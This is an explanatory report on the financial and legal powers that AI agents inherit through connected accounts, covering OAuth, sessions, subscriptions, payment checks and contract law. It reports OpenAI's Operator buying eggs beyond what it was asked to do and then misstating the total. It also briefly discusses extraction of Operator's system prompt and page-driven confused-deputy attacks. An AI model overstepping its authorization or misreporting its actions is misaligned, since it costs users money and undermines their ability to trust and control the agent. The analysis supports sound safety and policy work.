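# Dormant Financial and Legal Authority in Accounts Connected to AI Agents

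## What an agent receives when a user connects an account

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act on other systems, such as by reading mail, filling in forms, moving files or placing orders. To do this in a person's name, it needs access to that person's accounts. The user grants access by approving a permission screen, logging in to a browser that the agent operates, or handing over a password. A connected account is one that an agent can read or operate in any of these ways, and a delegated credential is the token, session or password that gives the agent access. People usually connect an account for one purpose, but the credential usually allows much more. On many accounts, it also allows the agent to spend the user's money or accept contract terms in the user's name.

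### The egg order

In February 2025 OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked through its own web browser, spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on a dozen eggs. *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) is Geoffrey Fowler's account of the purchase. Fowler had given Operator an address and asked it only to find the lowest-priced dozen eggs that a shop would deliver. To search, Operator needed logins for Fowler's grocery delivery accounts, which had credit cards on file. It first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order, and Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, an alert from Fowler's credit card app showed that Operator had placed an order, though it had declined an Instacart membership. The eggs cost $13.19,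 and the rest went to a tip, a priority fee, and delivery, service and bag charges. Operator then wrongly reported the total as $19.68.

Fowler's login gave Operator the technical power to buy. Technical power is what a system will let the agent do with the credential it holds, whatever the user intended. Operator's authorization, meaning what the user had actually allowed, expressly or by clear implication, was much smaller. It covered a search, and arguably filling a cart to see the fees. It did not cover pressing the order button. (Security standards use "authorization" for the access that a server grants to a program, which is closer to technical power. A program can have plenty of that and still lack the user's permission.)

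Dormant authority is the part of this gap that concerns money and law. It is an unused technical power to spend the user's money or bind the user legally that came with a connected account and that the user did not mean to grant. Fowler's saved card was dormant authority from the login until Operator used it. "I didn't think about it at the moment," Fowler wrote of the cards. Operator never used its power to start an Instacart membership, so that power stayed dormant. If Fowler had asked Operator to buy the eggs, its power to use the card would have been ordinary authorization. The power to delete someone's mail can do harm, but it falls outside the definition because deleting mail neither spends the user's money nor binds the user legally.

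The purchase was overreach, meaning that the agent exceeded its authorization although nobody had attacked it or asked it to do harm. OpenAI had foreseen the risk. According to its *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent should ask for approval before submitting an order. But that rule was part of the model's training and instructions, and the Instacart account had no matching limit. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes the instructions, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. Under these instructions, the model had to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, but was not supposed to ask before adding items to a cart.

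OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that on 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, the model asked for confirmation, on average, in 92% of the cases that called for it. Without safeguards, the model had made 13 errors on 100 typical requests. Five of those were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including a wrong item in a food order. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake, and it later trained a successor model on extra examples of when to confirm and when to refuse. Such training makes an agent less likely to use a dormant power but does not remove that power.

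### Access tokens and scopes

The most controlled way to connect an account is OAuth, a standard under which a service issues an outside program its own credential, so that the user need not share a password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, set out the procedure. Suppose a user wants an agent to read a calendar:

1. The agent's software sends the user's browser to the calendar service's authorization server, together with the software's identifier, the kinds of access it wants and a return address.
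2. The server logs the user in and establishes whether the user approves or refuses the request.
3. If the user approves, the server sends the browser back with a single-use code. Hardt recommends that the code last no more than ten minutes.
4. The agent's software presents the code directly to the server and proves its own identity.
5. The server checks the code and returns an access token, sometimes with a second token for renewals.

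The agent never receives the password. The software attaches the access token to each later request, and the calendar service checks the token before responding.

A scope is a short string of text, defined by the service, that sets which kinds of action a token permits. A token can carry several scopes, each adding to what the agent can do. If the calendar token has only a reading scope, the agent cannot create an event even if it misunderstands the request, a guarantee that Operator's confirmation rule did not offer.

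Access tokens expire, often quickly; the one in Hardt's worked example lasts an hour. But the software can use the renewal token (a "refresh token") to fetch new ones without asking the user again. To end the connection for good, the user has to revoke it at the service, which cuts off only that program. Revocation works less well when agents hand work to other agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, calls revocation largely unsolved in such chains because some kinds of token further down may keep working after the user cancels the first agent's access.

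Even a well-chosen scope allows more than a task needs, because it limits only the kind of action. A task may also limit which message the agent reads, which shop it buys from, how much it spends and how many times it acts. A user who wants an agent to find one plumber's invoice may have to let it read the whole mailbox if the mail service offers no narrower scope. A scope for placing orders would cover both a $6 order and a $600 one. Hardt's standard lets a server grant less than the program requested, on the user's instructions, but it doesn't require the consent screen to offer more than yes or no.

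General-purpose agents make the mismatch worse. Hardt's example of an outside program is a photo-printing service, which will need the same access to photos next month as it does today, but nobody can say in advance what access a flexible agent will need. Its developer can request broad scopes at the start, which gives the agent powers that most tasks don't require. Or the agent can ask for approval each time, and South expects users who face thousands of such requests to start approving them by reflex. Finer-grained credentials ease the problem where services support them.

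### Logged-in browsers

Operator used the Instacart website as a person would, without a token or scope. When someone logs in to a website, the server gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of text that commonly holds a random session identifier. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request to that site, and the server looks up the identifier to find the account. In *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the technical standard for cookies, Barth (2011) calls this "ambient authority", meaning that the browser supplies the proof of permission automatically, whatever prompted the request.

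A logged-in session normally allows any action the user could take. The session identifier points to an account but doesn't list permitted actions or record why the user logged in, so the server treats requests to view a price and to place an order alike, as coming from the user. An agent that can click can therefore reach the saved cards, the subscription settings and the checkbox that accepts new terms. Some sites do ask for the password again, or for a one-time code, before they send money or change a payment method.

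To the service, the agent's activity looks like the user browsing. South notes that such agents bypass the controls that services built for outside programs, and that it is nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's.

The login step can also protect users less than it appears to. Operator gave the user control of its browser to type a password, and OpenAI promised not to collect or screenshot anything the user entered in that mode. But Operator didn't need Fowler's passwords, because after a successful login its browser held the cookie, which was enough to access the account.

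A session ends when the user logs out or when the cookie expires or is deleted, not necessarily when the agent finishes its task. Barth suggests two weeks as a reasonable life for a typical session identifier, which is far longer than a price check takes. Willison (2025) noted that Operator kept cookies between sessions by default and that users could easily forget to erase them, although OpenAI provided a button that logged Operator out of every site at once. A login supplied for one errand could thus remain open during the next, unrelated one. OpenAI has since folded Operator into ChatGPT, and in December 2025 it announced an Instacart app with its own checkout inside the chat (OpenAI, 2025), but an agent that drives a browser can still do whatever the session allows.

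### Shared passwords

The oldest method is to give the program the username and password. Hardt presents OAuth as a solution to the problems this causes. The program has to store the password, usually in readable form. It gets far more access than it needs, and the user cannot limit how long that access lasts or which parts of the account it covers. The user can shut out one program only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any of these programs exposes the password and everything it protects.

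An agent with a password can do everything a session allows, and it can start a new session whenever the old one ends, so logging it out does little to stop it. It can also pass checks that ask for the password again. The service receives an ordinary login, perhaps from an unfamiliar device. A second factor, such as a code sent to the user's phone, may stop the agent unless the user shares the code too.

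*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) now forbids the variant of OAuth in which a program collects the user's password and exchanges it for a token, partly because it trains people to type passwords in places other than the service's own login page. The rule covers only OAuth systems, so it does not prevent a user from pasting a password into a chat with an agent.

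### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that uses the user's browser session or password impersonates the user, a term that doesn't imply fraud in security engineering. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation as holding another party's rights within some defined area and being indistinguishable from that party there. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and its token typically names both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it. If Operator had ordered the eggs with such a token, Instacart's records could have shown that Operator placed the order for Fowler. Instacart could also have set a separate rule for agents, such as sending a confirmation request to the customer's phone.

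Connecting through OAuth does not guarantee this. South reports that services often log an agent's request exactly as they log the user's, which leaves little evidence when someone later disputes a charge. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that existing specifications supply useful parts but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user.

An agent's dormant authority depends on how much its credential allows, whether the agent impersonates the user or acts as an identified delegate. Jones and colleagues point out that an impersonator's rights can be narrow and brief, and by the same logic a properly identified delegate can hold sweeping ones. Naming the agent mostly helps establish afterwards who did what.

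A United States appeals court has already had to decide who is accessing a site when an AI agent acts for a user. Amazon had won a preliminary order that stopped Perplexity's AI tool from buying items for users on Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August 2026 because Amazon was unlikely to show that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Under the ruling, as Rijo (2026) summarizes it in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The decision concerned a preliminary order under hacking law, and whether a purchase binds the user is a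 separate question of contract and agency law.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Under the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a program should hold only the powers its present task needs. This guards against accidents as much as attacks, since a program cannot misuse a power it does not have. Lodderstedt and colleagues apply the principle to access tokens, which they say should be restricted to the minimum for the particular application or use case. Even that may be too broad for an agent. A shopping agent sometimes needs the power to buy, so a credential limited to what the application needs would still let it buy when the user only wants prices. A browser session is broader still, because it is not limited even to what the application needs.

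Unneeded authority becomes more dangerous when someone else can influence how a program uses it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write there. The compiler had some authority from the company and some from the user, but no way to indicate which it was using. A program that is led to misuse its legitimate authority in this way is called a confused deputy.

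An agent in a logged-in browser is in much the same position. It acts with the authority of the user's session but takes directions from both the user and the pages it reads, and the browser attaches the cookie to an order whether the user or a page prompted the click. Barth lists "confused deputy" among the names for the weakness that ambient authority creates. Hardy's remedy was a credential that both identifies a particular object and permits action on it, so that the program has to choose the authority that fits the task. Nothing in Fowler's account suggests that Instacart's pages tricked Operator, and the egg order looks like plain overreach. But if a page had tricked Operator, the agent could have charged the same saved card.

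## Purchases, subscriptions and donations within an agent's reach

How much an agent can spend through a connected account depends on what payment methods and balances the service stores and what actions it offers. An agent logged in to a newspaper site may be able to do nothing worse than switch the user to a more expensive subscription. At a large online shop, it may be able to charge a saved card, spend a gift balance, start a membership trial and add a donation at checkout. The user can recover money spent in some of these ways far more easily than in others.

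### Stored cards and one-click purchases

A stored payment method is a card, bank account or balance that a service keeps on file and can charge without anyone entering the details again. For a card, the service usually keeps the number, or a substitute number that works only for that merchant, along with the expiry date and billing address. Card industry security rules forbid merchants to keep the printed security code once the bank has approved a payment, but many shops charge a saved card later without asking for the code again.

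In an ordinary checkout, the customer fills a cart, picks an address and a card, and commits to paying only by pressing a final button such as "Place order". One-click buying removes most of those steps. A "Buy now" button on the product page charges the default card and ships to the default address, sometimes after one confirmation screen. An agent comparing prices has to open the pages that contain this button.

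Some tools let the user authorize a purchase long before the charge. In *Your AI can shop for you*, reporters at the Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL tested an Amazon tool that buys a product when its price falls to a target. The user authorizes the purchase by setting that target. An agent asked to watch a price could set up an automatic purchase when the user wanted only an alert, and the user would then have to find and cancel the instruction before the price fell.

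Ordinary purchases are the easiest spending to undo. A customer can often cancel an order before the shop dispatches it and return most goods afterwards. EU law gives online buyers 14 days to withdraw from most purchases without a reason. The right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly, and it generally ends for a download once the download begins with the buyer's consent. The United States has no general federal right to return an online purchase, so whether a buyer can return something usually depends on the shop's policy.

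### Trials, renewals and upgrades

An agent can start a free trial, which Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes as an offer that costs nothing, or little, for a set period and then costs more unless the customer cancels. Magazine and streaming subscriptions that renew automatically work in a similar way, as do regular deliveries such as bottled water. All of these are negative options, which *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines as any sales condition under which the seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance.

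A customer who clicks "Start free trial" accepts terms that let the seller charge their card later. When the trial ends, the seller's billing system charges the card without any further click. An agent that must ask before making a purchase may not count a $0 sign-up as one, so it could start the trial without asking. By the time the first charge arrives, the user may have forgotten the task that led to it.

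News Media Europe (2025), a publishers' association, says sellers take card details at the start of a trial to stop people from signing up repeatedly, protect content from bots, and move readers "seamlessly" to a subscription.

A subscription can start with a small charge and later cost much more. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) covers a case by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, against a network of apps. The alleged practices include a $1.99 charge that became $45 a month, or $540 over a year. An agent that checked only the initial amount due would have missed the increase.

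An agent can upgrade a subscription even more easily, because the service already has a card and an agreement to charge it. The service may bill the difference as soon as the plan changes. In a work account where the software supplier charges per user, an agent may add a monthly fee by inviting a colleague to a shared workspace, and the button it clicks may not mention money. A downgrade often takes effect only at the end of the billing period.

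Cancelling a subscription usually stops future charges but doesn't refund the current period. Deleting the app doesn't normally cancel the subscription. Replacing the payment card may not stop the charges either, because card networks run services that pass replacement card numbers to merchants.

### Renewal rules in the United States and Europe

The main US federal statute on online renewals is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, or ROSCA. Before charging for an online negative option, a seller must disclose the important terms and obtain the customer's express informed consent. The seller must also offer a simple way to stop the charges.

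In 2024 the FTC adopted a stricter "click-to-cancel" rule, which required that leaving a subscription be no harder than joining it. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down on 8 July 2025 because the FTC had not carried out a preliminary analysis that the law requires, according to McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule*. The ruling left the agency with an older rule, whose substance dates from 1973 according to Greenberg Traurig.

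The FTC has since restarted its rulemaking with an advance notice on 13 March, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), in which it asked the public whether the older rule needs amending. Comments closed on 13 April. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the FTC may now propose a new rule, propose narrower amendments or take no further action. Meanwhile, it brings cases under ROSCA and its general power against unfair or deceptive practices, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

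Some state and city rules go further. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). California requires yearly reminders for many renewing subscriptions.

In the EU, a consumer can withdraw from most online subscriptions within 14 days. Inside Privacy, a law blog, notes that this period starts when the contract does, even if the contract begins with a free trial. A month-long trial therefore outlasts it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the consumer gets a second 14 days when the trial becomes a paid contract only if the seller did not clearly say beforehand that this would happen.

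ECC-Net, the network of European consumer centres, reports that national rules in Germany and France also require a cancel button on websites that sell subscriptions, and that French traders must tell customers about an upcoming renewal. Italy has a reminder rule too. Germany has also required an online withdrawal button since June 2026, according to *EU plant Digital Fairness Act* (Bergmann, 2026).

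On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposed regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Article 20 would require sellers to remind customers before a free trial became paid and to obtain their active acceptance, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid*. Bergmann adds that sellers would have to give notice before every automatic renewal and let customers cancel in a few clicks.

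None of this is law yet, and Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text. The proposed start is 12 months after the regulation enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

If users had to confirm before a free trial became a paid subscription, a forgotten trial would lapse instead of turning into a bill. This would help less while an agent is still connected, because an agent that can start a trial can also press "Continue with paid plan". It may also archive the reminder if it manages the user's mail. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the existing framework doesn't expressly mention the use of AI tools to conclude or manage contracts.

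### Donations, tips and recurring gifts

Donations use the same stored card, but the donor receives nothing to send back. Charities take donations on their own sites, and many shops and payment apps also offer a donation option. Clicking a "Donate" button commits the money at once, while ticking a donation box at a shop's checkout commits it only when someone places the order. Donation forms often put the choice between "one-time" and "monthly" next to the amount, so a single wrong selection can turn a $5 gift into $60 a year.

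Legal protections for purchases may not cover gifts. Return and withdrawal rights generally apply to sales of goods or services, and ROSCA appears to exclude pure gifts because it covers charges for goods or services. A refund therefore depends largely on the charity or the platform, which may already have passed the money on. Cancelling a monthly gift stops future payments but does not refund earlier ones.

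Under European law, a consumer can already reclaim an extra payment, such as a donation, that the seller added through a pre-ticked box. Bergmann reports that the proposed Act would ban pre-ticked extras outright. Neither rule covers cases where an agent ticks an empty box.

A tip is usually a gift attached to a purchase, and many apps suggest or preselect an amount. Operator's egg order included a tip. Some delivery apps let the customer lower a tip for a short time after delivery. A viewer who tips a live streamer is less likely to get the money back.

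### Spending that does not look like payment

Fowler learned about the eggs from a credit card alert. If an agent spends points or a balance already in the account, the card issuer sends no alert because there is no card payment.

Airline, hotel and shop accounts hold loyalty points that members can exchange for travel, goods or gift cards. The button that completes the exchange is usually labelled with a word such as "Redeem" and the number of points required, so an agent told not to spend money might treat the exchange as free. Cancelling a booking may restore the points, sometimes for a fee. Transfers from one loyalty programme to another are usually final.

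A gift balance works like cash that only one shop accepts. Some shops apply it to an order automatically before they charge a payment card. If the shop allows it, an agent can also spend the balance on another gift card. The shop may email that card's code to a recipient within minutes, and shops rarely take such codes back.

Paying with in-app currency takes two steps. The user first buys coins or gems with real money, which may require a password or fingerprint. Spending them later often requires neither, and the price on the screen is in coins. The *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, called for a ban on currencies that users buy with real money, and for a 14-day right to withdraw from in-app purchases. The European Commission's milder proposal would require traders to show the real-money value of items priced in such currencies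 and to switch the currencies off by default for minors, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Showing that value would at least give an agent a figure to compare with the user's spending limit.

In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle an FTC complaint about children's in-app purchases. The FTC alleged that Apple had not told parents that typing a password to approve one purchase also opened a 15-minute window for further purchases. Children could then buy more than their parents had approved, and an agent in a logged-in session could likewise exceed what the account holder approved.

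An agent with access to an advertising account can increase spending by changing a setting. Google Ads, for example, asks for an average daily budget and may spend up to twice that amount on a given day, but generally no more than 30.4 times the amount in a month. An agent that enters $200 instead of $20 and presses "Save" therefore raises the monthly limit from $608 to $6,080. The advertiser can lower the budget at any time but still owes for clicks the ads have already received.

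Metered cloud services, which rent out computing by use, may have no purchase button. The customer agrees to pay when opening the billing account, and from then on, starting a server is enough to incur charges. A server priced at $1 an hour costs $24 a day, or $8,760 a year, if nobody turns it off. Customers can set budgets, but these often only send a warning, based on usage figures that can be hours old. Deleting the server stops the charges, but any refund for time already used depends mostly on the provider's goodwill.

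### Payment checks and their exemptions

A shop or bank may require a second check before a payment goes through. The simplest is for the shop to ask again for the card's security code, which an agent doesn't have unless the user has shared it or stored it in the browser. The shop or bank may also send a one-time code to the user's phone. A code sent by email gives less protection if the agent can read the mailbox.

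Banks often run their own check through 3-D Secure, a protocol that brings the card's issuing bank into an online checkout. It works in a few steps:

1. The shop sends the bank information about the order, the customer and the device.
2. The bank estimates the risk of fraud.
3. If the risk looks low, the bank lets the payment continue, and the customer may notice nothing.
4. Otherwise, the bank challenges the customer, for example by asking for a one-time code or an approval in its app.

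This procedure is meant to detect theft, and an agent's overreach may not resemble theft. If an agent uses the customer's own browser and ships to the usual address, the order may appear low-risk.

European law normally requires a payer who starts an electronic payment to prove their identity with two independent factors of different kinds: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), or a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). This is called "strong customer authentication". For online payments, the approval must also apply to a specific amount and payee, both of which the payer must be able to see. That would give a user a good chance of stopping an unwanted order, but the rule has several exceptions.

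| Payment | When it can skip the second factor in the EU |
|---|---|
| Small online payment | Up to €30, until unchecked payments since the last full check pass €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses |
| Low-risk online payment | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the payment provider's fraud rate |
| Trusted payee | The payer has put the merchant on a list at the bank |
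| Fixed recurring payment | Every payment after the first, if the amount and the payee stay the same |
| Merchant-initiated payment | The merchant sends the charge under an earlier agreement, which the payer normally had to authenticate |

The first four are exemptions that a bank may decline to apply. Merchant-initiated payments fall outside the rule because the payer does not start them. These include much subscription billing, even when the amount varies from month to month. A payer can therefore pass one full check when setting up a subscription and not be checked again for later payments.

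The United States has no general equivalent for online card purchases. Shops and banks largely decide for themselves when to check, and each extra step makes some customers give up. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity verification company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that customers who have logged in to a shop "don't have to go back in and re-verify anything". Painter sells such verification and overstates the point, since some sites do check again. But a charge to a stored card can go through without a check at any stage. The shop already has the card number and need not ask for the code, and the bank may judge the order ordinary. Spending points or a gift balance doesn't involve the bank.

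### What three clicks could cost in a year

In an invented example, a user logs an agent in to a shop account and asks it only to compare prices. The account has a saved card, and the shop also allows the agent to place a $31 order, start a one-month free trial of a membership that then costs $15 a month, and tick a box for a $5 monthly gift to charity. The agent does all three on 1 January, and nobody cancels anything.

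| Action on 1 January | Charged that day | Charged later in the year | Total for the year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $31 order | $31 | $0 | $31 |
| Free trial, then $15 a month | $0 | 11 × $15 = $165 | $165 |
| $5 monthly gift | $5 | 11 × $5 = $55 | $60 |
| **All three** | **$36** | **$220** | **$256** |

On the first day, the card statement shows only 14% of the year's cost. The trial, the most expensive of the three, doesn't appear on it. If the user notices and cancels both recurring charges on 31 March, the loss before any refund is $76. If nobody notices, the second year costs another $240, even if the agent does nothing more.

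If the same amounts were in euros and European rules applied, the €31 order would be slightly too large for the small-payment exemption, though the bank could still exempt it as low-risk. The user would normally have to authenticate the membership and the monthly gift once each, at the start. After that, 22 of the year's 24 charges could go through without another check, compared with possibly all 24 in the United States.

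The agent could also spend more than $256. The same login would let it place a second order, or a much larger one, up to whatever the shop and the card issuer allow.

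## When an agent's click binds the user to a contract

The free trial in the example above cost nothing on 1 January, but to start it the agent had to accept the membership's terms. US statutes clearly allow software to form a contract. The law is much less clear about when that contract binds a person who never asked for it, and courts have barely begun to consider the question.

### How a click forms a contract

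Clickwrap means contract terms that a customer accepts by clicking a button or ticking a box on a page that shows the terms or links to them. The customer need not have read them. US courts generally ask whether the page gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and whether the customer then did something that unambiguously showed agreement. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce an arbitration clause because the website put its notice in tiny grey type and did not tell visitors that pressing "continue" meant accepting the terms.

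That test assumes a human visitor. An agent that reads a page's code can read tiny grey type as easily as a headline, and it may click the button without telling the user about either. Notice to a human representative usually counts as notice to the person represented, but no court seems to have decided whether that rule applies to software.

### What the US statutes settle

The main state law on the subject is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state has enacted it except New York, which has its own law. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to records "without review or action by an individual". AI agents arguably fit this definition, but if the agent stops and the user presses the final button, the click is the user's own.

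Section 14 covers contracts made by software. Minnesota's version, *325L.14 Automated Transactions* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". This applies when a shopping agent buys through an automated checkout. Another clause covers a person dealing with a program, as in most online shopping today. The lack of human review therefore does not by itself prevent a contract. But Section 14 provides only that a contract "may" form this way, and it leaves the terms to other law.

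Who is party to the contract depends first on section 9, under which an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". A company can prove that it was the person's act in any way, including by showing how well its security procedure identifies people. Under the official comments, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as that person's acts.

Two California cases show how much proof a court may want that an electronic signature is the user's own. In *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group* (2014), an employer could not enforce an arbitration agreement because its witness never explained how she knew that the employee had signed it. In *Espejo v. Southern California Permanente Medical Group* (2016), another employer succeeded by describing the private username and password that a signer needed. An agent in a logged-in account would pass the check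 described in *Espejo* because it has the user's login.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise bars denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Proskauer observes that whether this condition is met depends on the terms of the deal and general contract law.

Section 10 of UETA also lets an individual escape the result of an error made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as a shop's checkout system, if that system "did not provide an opportunity for the prevention or correction of the error". The individual must promptly report the error, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. A company cannot remove this right in its terms.

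The rule helps less when the user's own agent makes the error. Proskauer gives the example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs. Because the agent made the mistake, a court would have to treat it as the user's own before applying the rule. Even then, most checkouts show a review page, which gives an opportunity to correct the order whether or not the agent uses it.

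Outside these rules, section 10 leaves errors to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake. When only one party is mistaken, the law generally excuses that party from the contract only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An order for 101 packs of dog food might alert a shop to a mistake, but an unwanted trial subscription looks the same to the seller as any other.

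### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

Agency law governs when a representative's acts bind the person represented, the principal. In law, the representative is called an "agent" and is a person or a company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so programs cannot be agents in this sense. A court could still borrow agency law's tests for a case involving an AI agent, because they address the same problem of a go-between that exceeds its instructions.

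Actual authority is the power a representative has because of what the principal communicated to them. It extends to steps that are necessary or incidental to the task. If a user asks for a price that a supplier shows only to registered customers, registering and accepting the site's ordinary terms may well be incidental. They would not be incidental if the price were on a public page. Buying a membership or promising to cover the supplier's legal costs would go beyond the task in either case.

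Apparent authority is the power a third party reasonably believes a representative has because of what the principal did or allowed. The representative's own claims cannot create it. A user who connects an account allows the agent to operate it, and a shop cannot see an instruction such as "only compare prices". But when the agent impersonates the user, the shop doesn't believe it is dealing with a representative. The doctrine fits better when the agent identifies itself as an agent. A shop might then reasonably assume that a shopping agent can make purchases, but it would have less reason to assume that the agent can waive the user's right to sue.

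A principal can also ratify an unauthorized act, which means approving it afterwards, either expressly or by conduct such as keeping the goods or using the membership. The principal normally has to know the important facts when doing so. Ratification covers the whole transaction, so a user who discovers the trial and then uses its free delivery cannot reject the arbitration clause. Silence can also count as ratification if the user knows about the contract and would be expected to object.

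### Two readings of an unrequested click

On one reading, the contract binds the user because the click came from the user's authenticated account. UETA's introductory note supports this reading, stating that machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine". The comments to section 14 address the objection that nobody meant to agree by stating that "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". Binding the user is also arguably fair, because the user chose the agent and connected the account, while the shop saw only a normal login and had no way to learn the limits of the agent's task.

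Courts have held people and companies to clicks and computer errors they did not intend. In 1972 a federal appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy that its computer had wrongly reinstated. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court enforced Uber's arbitration clause against a couple hurt in a car crash. The couple said their 12-year-old daughter had accepted the terms on her mother's phone while ordering food.

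On the other reading, the contract doesn't bind the user because the agent had no authority to make the click. The login proves which account was used but doesn't prove that the user agreed. Section 9 requires an act of the person, and a user who told an agent to compare prices didn't tell it to join anything. State Farm ran its own computer for its own business, whereas a consumer doesn't program an AI agent and may be unable to limit what a logged-in session allows.

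Proskauer finds a related weakness in the phrase "programming and use", which seems to be based on the assumption that the programmer and the user want roughly the same thing. But a developer might build an agent that favours a particular shop at the expense of the user's interests. UETA's comments also rely on the premise that a tool "has no independent volition of its own", which is harder to apply to a program that chooses its own steps.

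For routine terms, the first reading looks stronger. The shop has a clean record of acceptance from a real account, and it never saw the user's evidence, which is a private conversation with a program. The second reading is stronger if the shop knew that an agent was clicking, if the term was unusual, or if the user objected as soon as they learned of the contract.

A recent ruling gives the first reading some indirect support. In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit wrote that Perplexity's agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). If the agent is only a tool, its click looks more like the user's own. But the judges were interpreting a hacking statute, and they noted that there was little or no case law on who is responsible for what AI agents do. No court appears to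 have decided whether a consumer must honour terms that an AI agent accepted without being asked.

### English and European approaches

English law judges agreement objectively, by what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot be the user's representative in law. In 2007 the High Court accepted that an automated system could conclude insurance contracts without a human considering each one, and in *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024) the Court of Appeal held that a lottery player was bound by online terms he had accepted by clicking. A click from the user's account would therefore look like acceptance unless the shop knew, or should have known, that the user did not mean it.

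Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, unfair terms do not bind a consumer, though an English court can still hold the consumer to the rest of the contract. A clause that forces a consumer to arbitrate a claim of £5,000 or less is automatically unfair.

In the EU, national law mostly decides whether a contract exists. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2011 that a woman was not liable to a bidder who sought more than €32,000 in damages over an eBay listing that her partner had posted from her account without her knowledge. The court applied the ordinary rules on representation and found that careless handling of a password was not enough to make her responsible. The case helps a user whose agent exceeded its task, but the comparison is imperfect because the woman had not set her partner to work on the account, and German lawyers generally attribute a program's declarations to the person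 who runs it.

German law also lets people rescind a declaration they made by mistake if they act promptly, though they must usually compensate the other side for relying on it. In 2005 the same court let an online retailer undo the sale of a laptop that a software fault had priced at €245 instead of €2,650. Whether a user could rescind an AI agent's choice is unsettled, because the program may have transmitted exactly the choice it generated.

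Under EU consumer law, an online order that obliges a consumer to pay doesn't bind the consumer unless the button's label states this obligation, in words such as "order with obligation to pay". A button labelled "Continue" is therefore not enough, whether a person or an agent clicks it.

### What one acceptance can carry

Ticking a single box often means accepting thousands of words of terms. At many US companies, these include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and usually bars customers from suing as a group. Such a clause can cover disputes that have little to do with the service the customer signed up for. In 2024, Disney argued that a man had to arbitrate his lawsuit over his wife's death, which followed a restaurant meal at its Florida resort, partly because he had signed up for a Disney+ trial in 2019. Disney dropped the argument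 after public criticism, so no court ruled on it.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses, such as the cost of defending claims caused by the customer's conduct. It costs nothing when the contract is accepted, so an agent has no price to compare with a budget, and the amount eventually owed may be unlimited. Renewal terms are easier to spot because they refer to payment.

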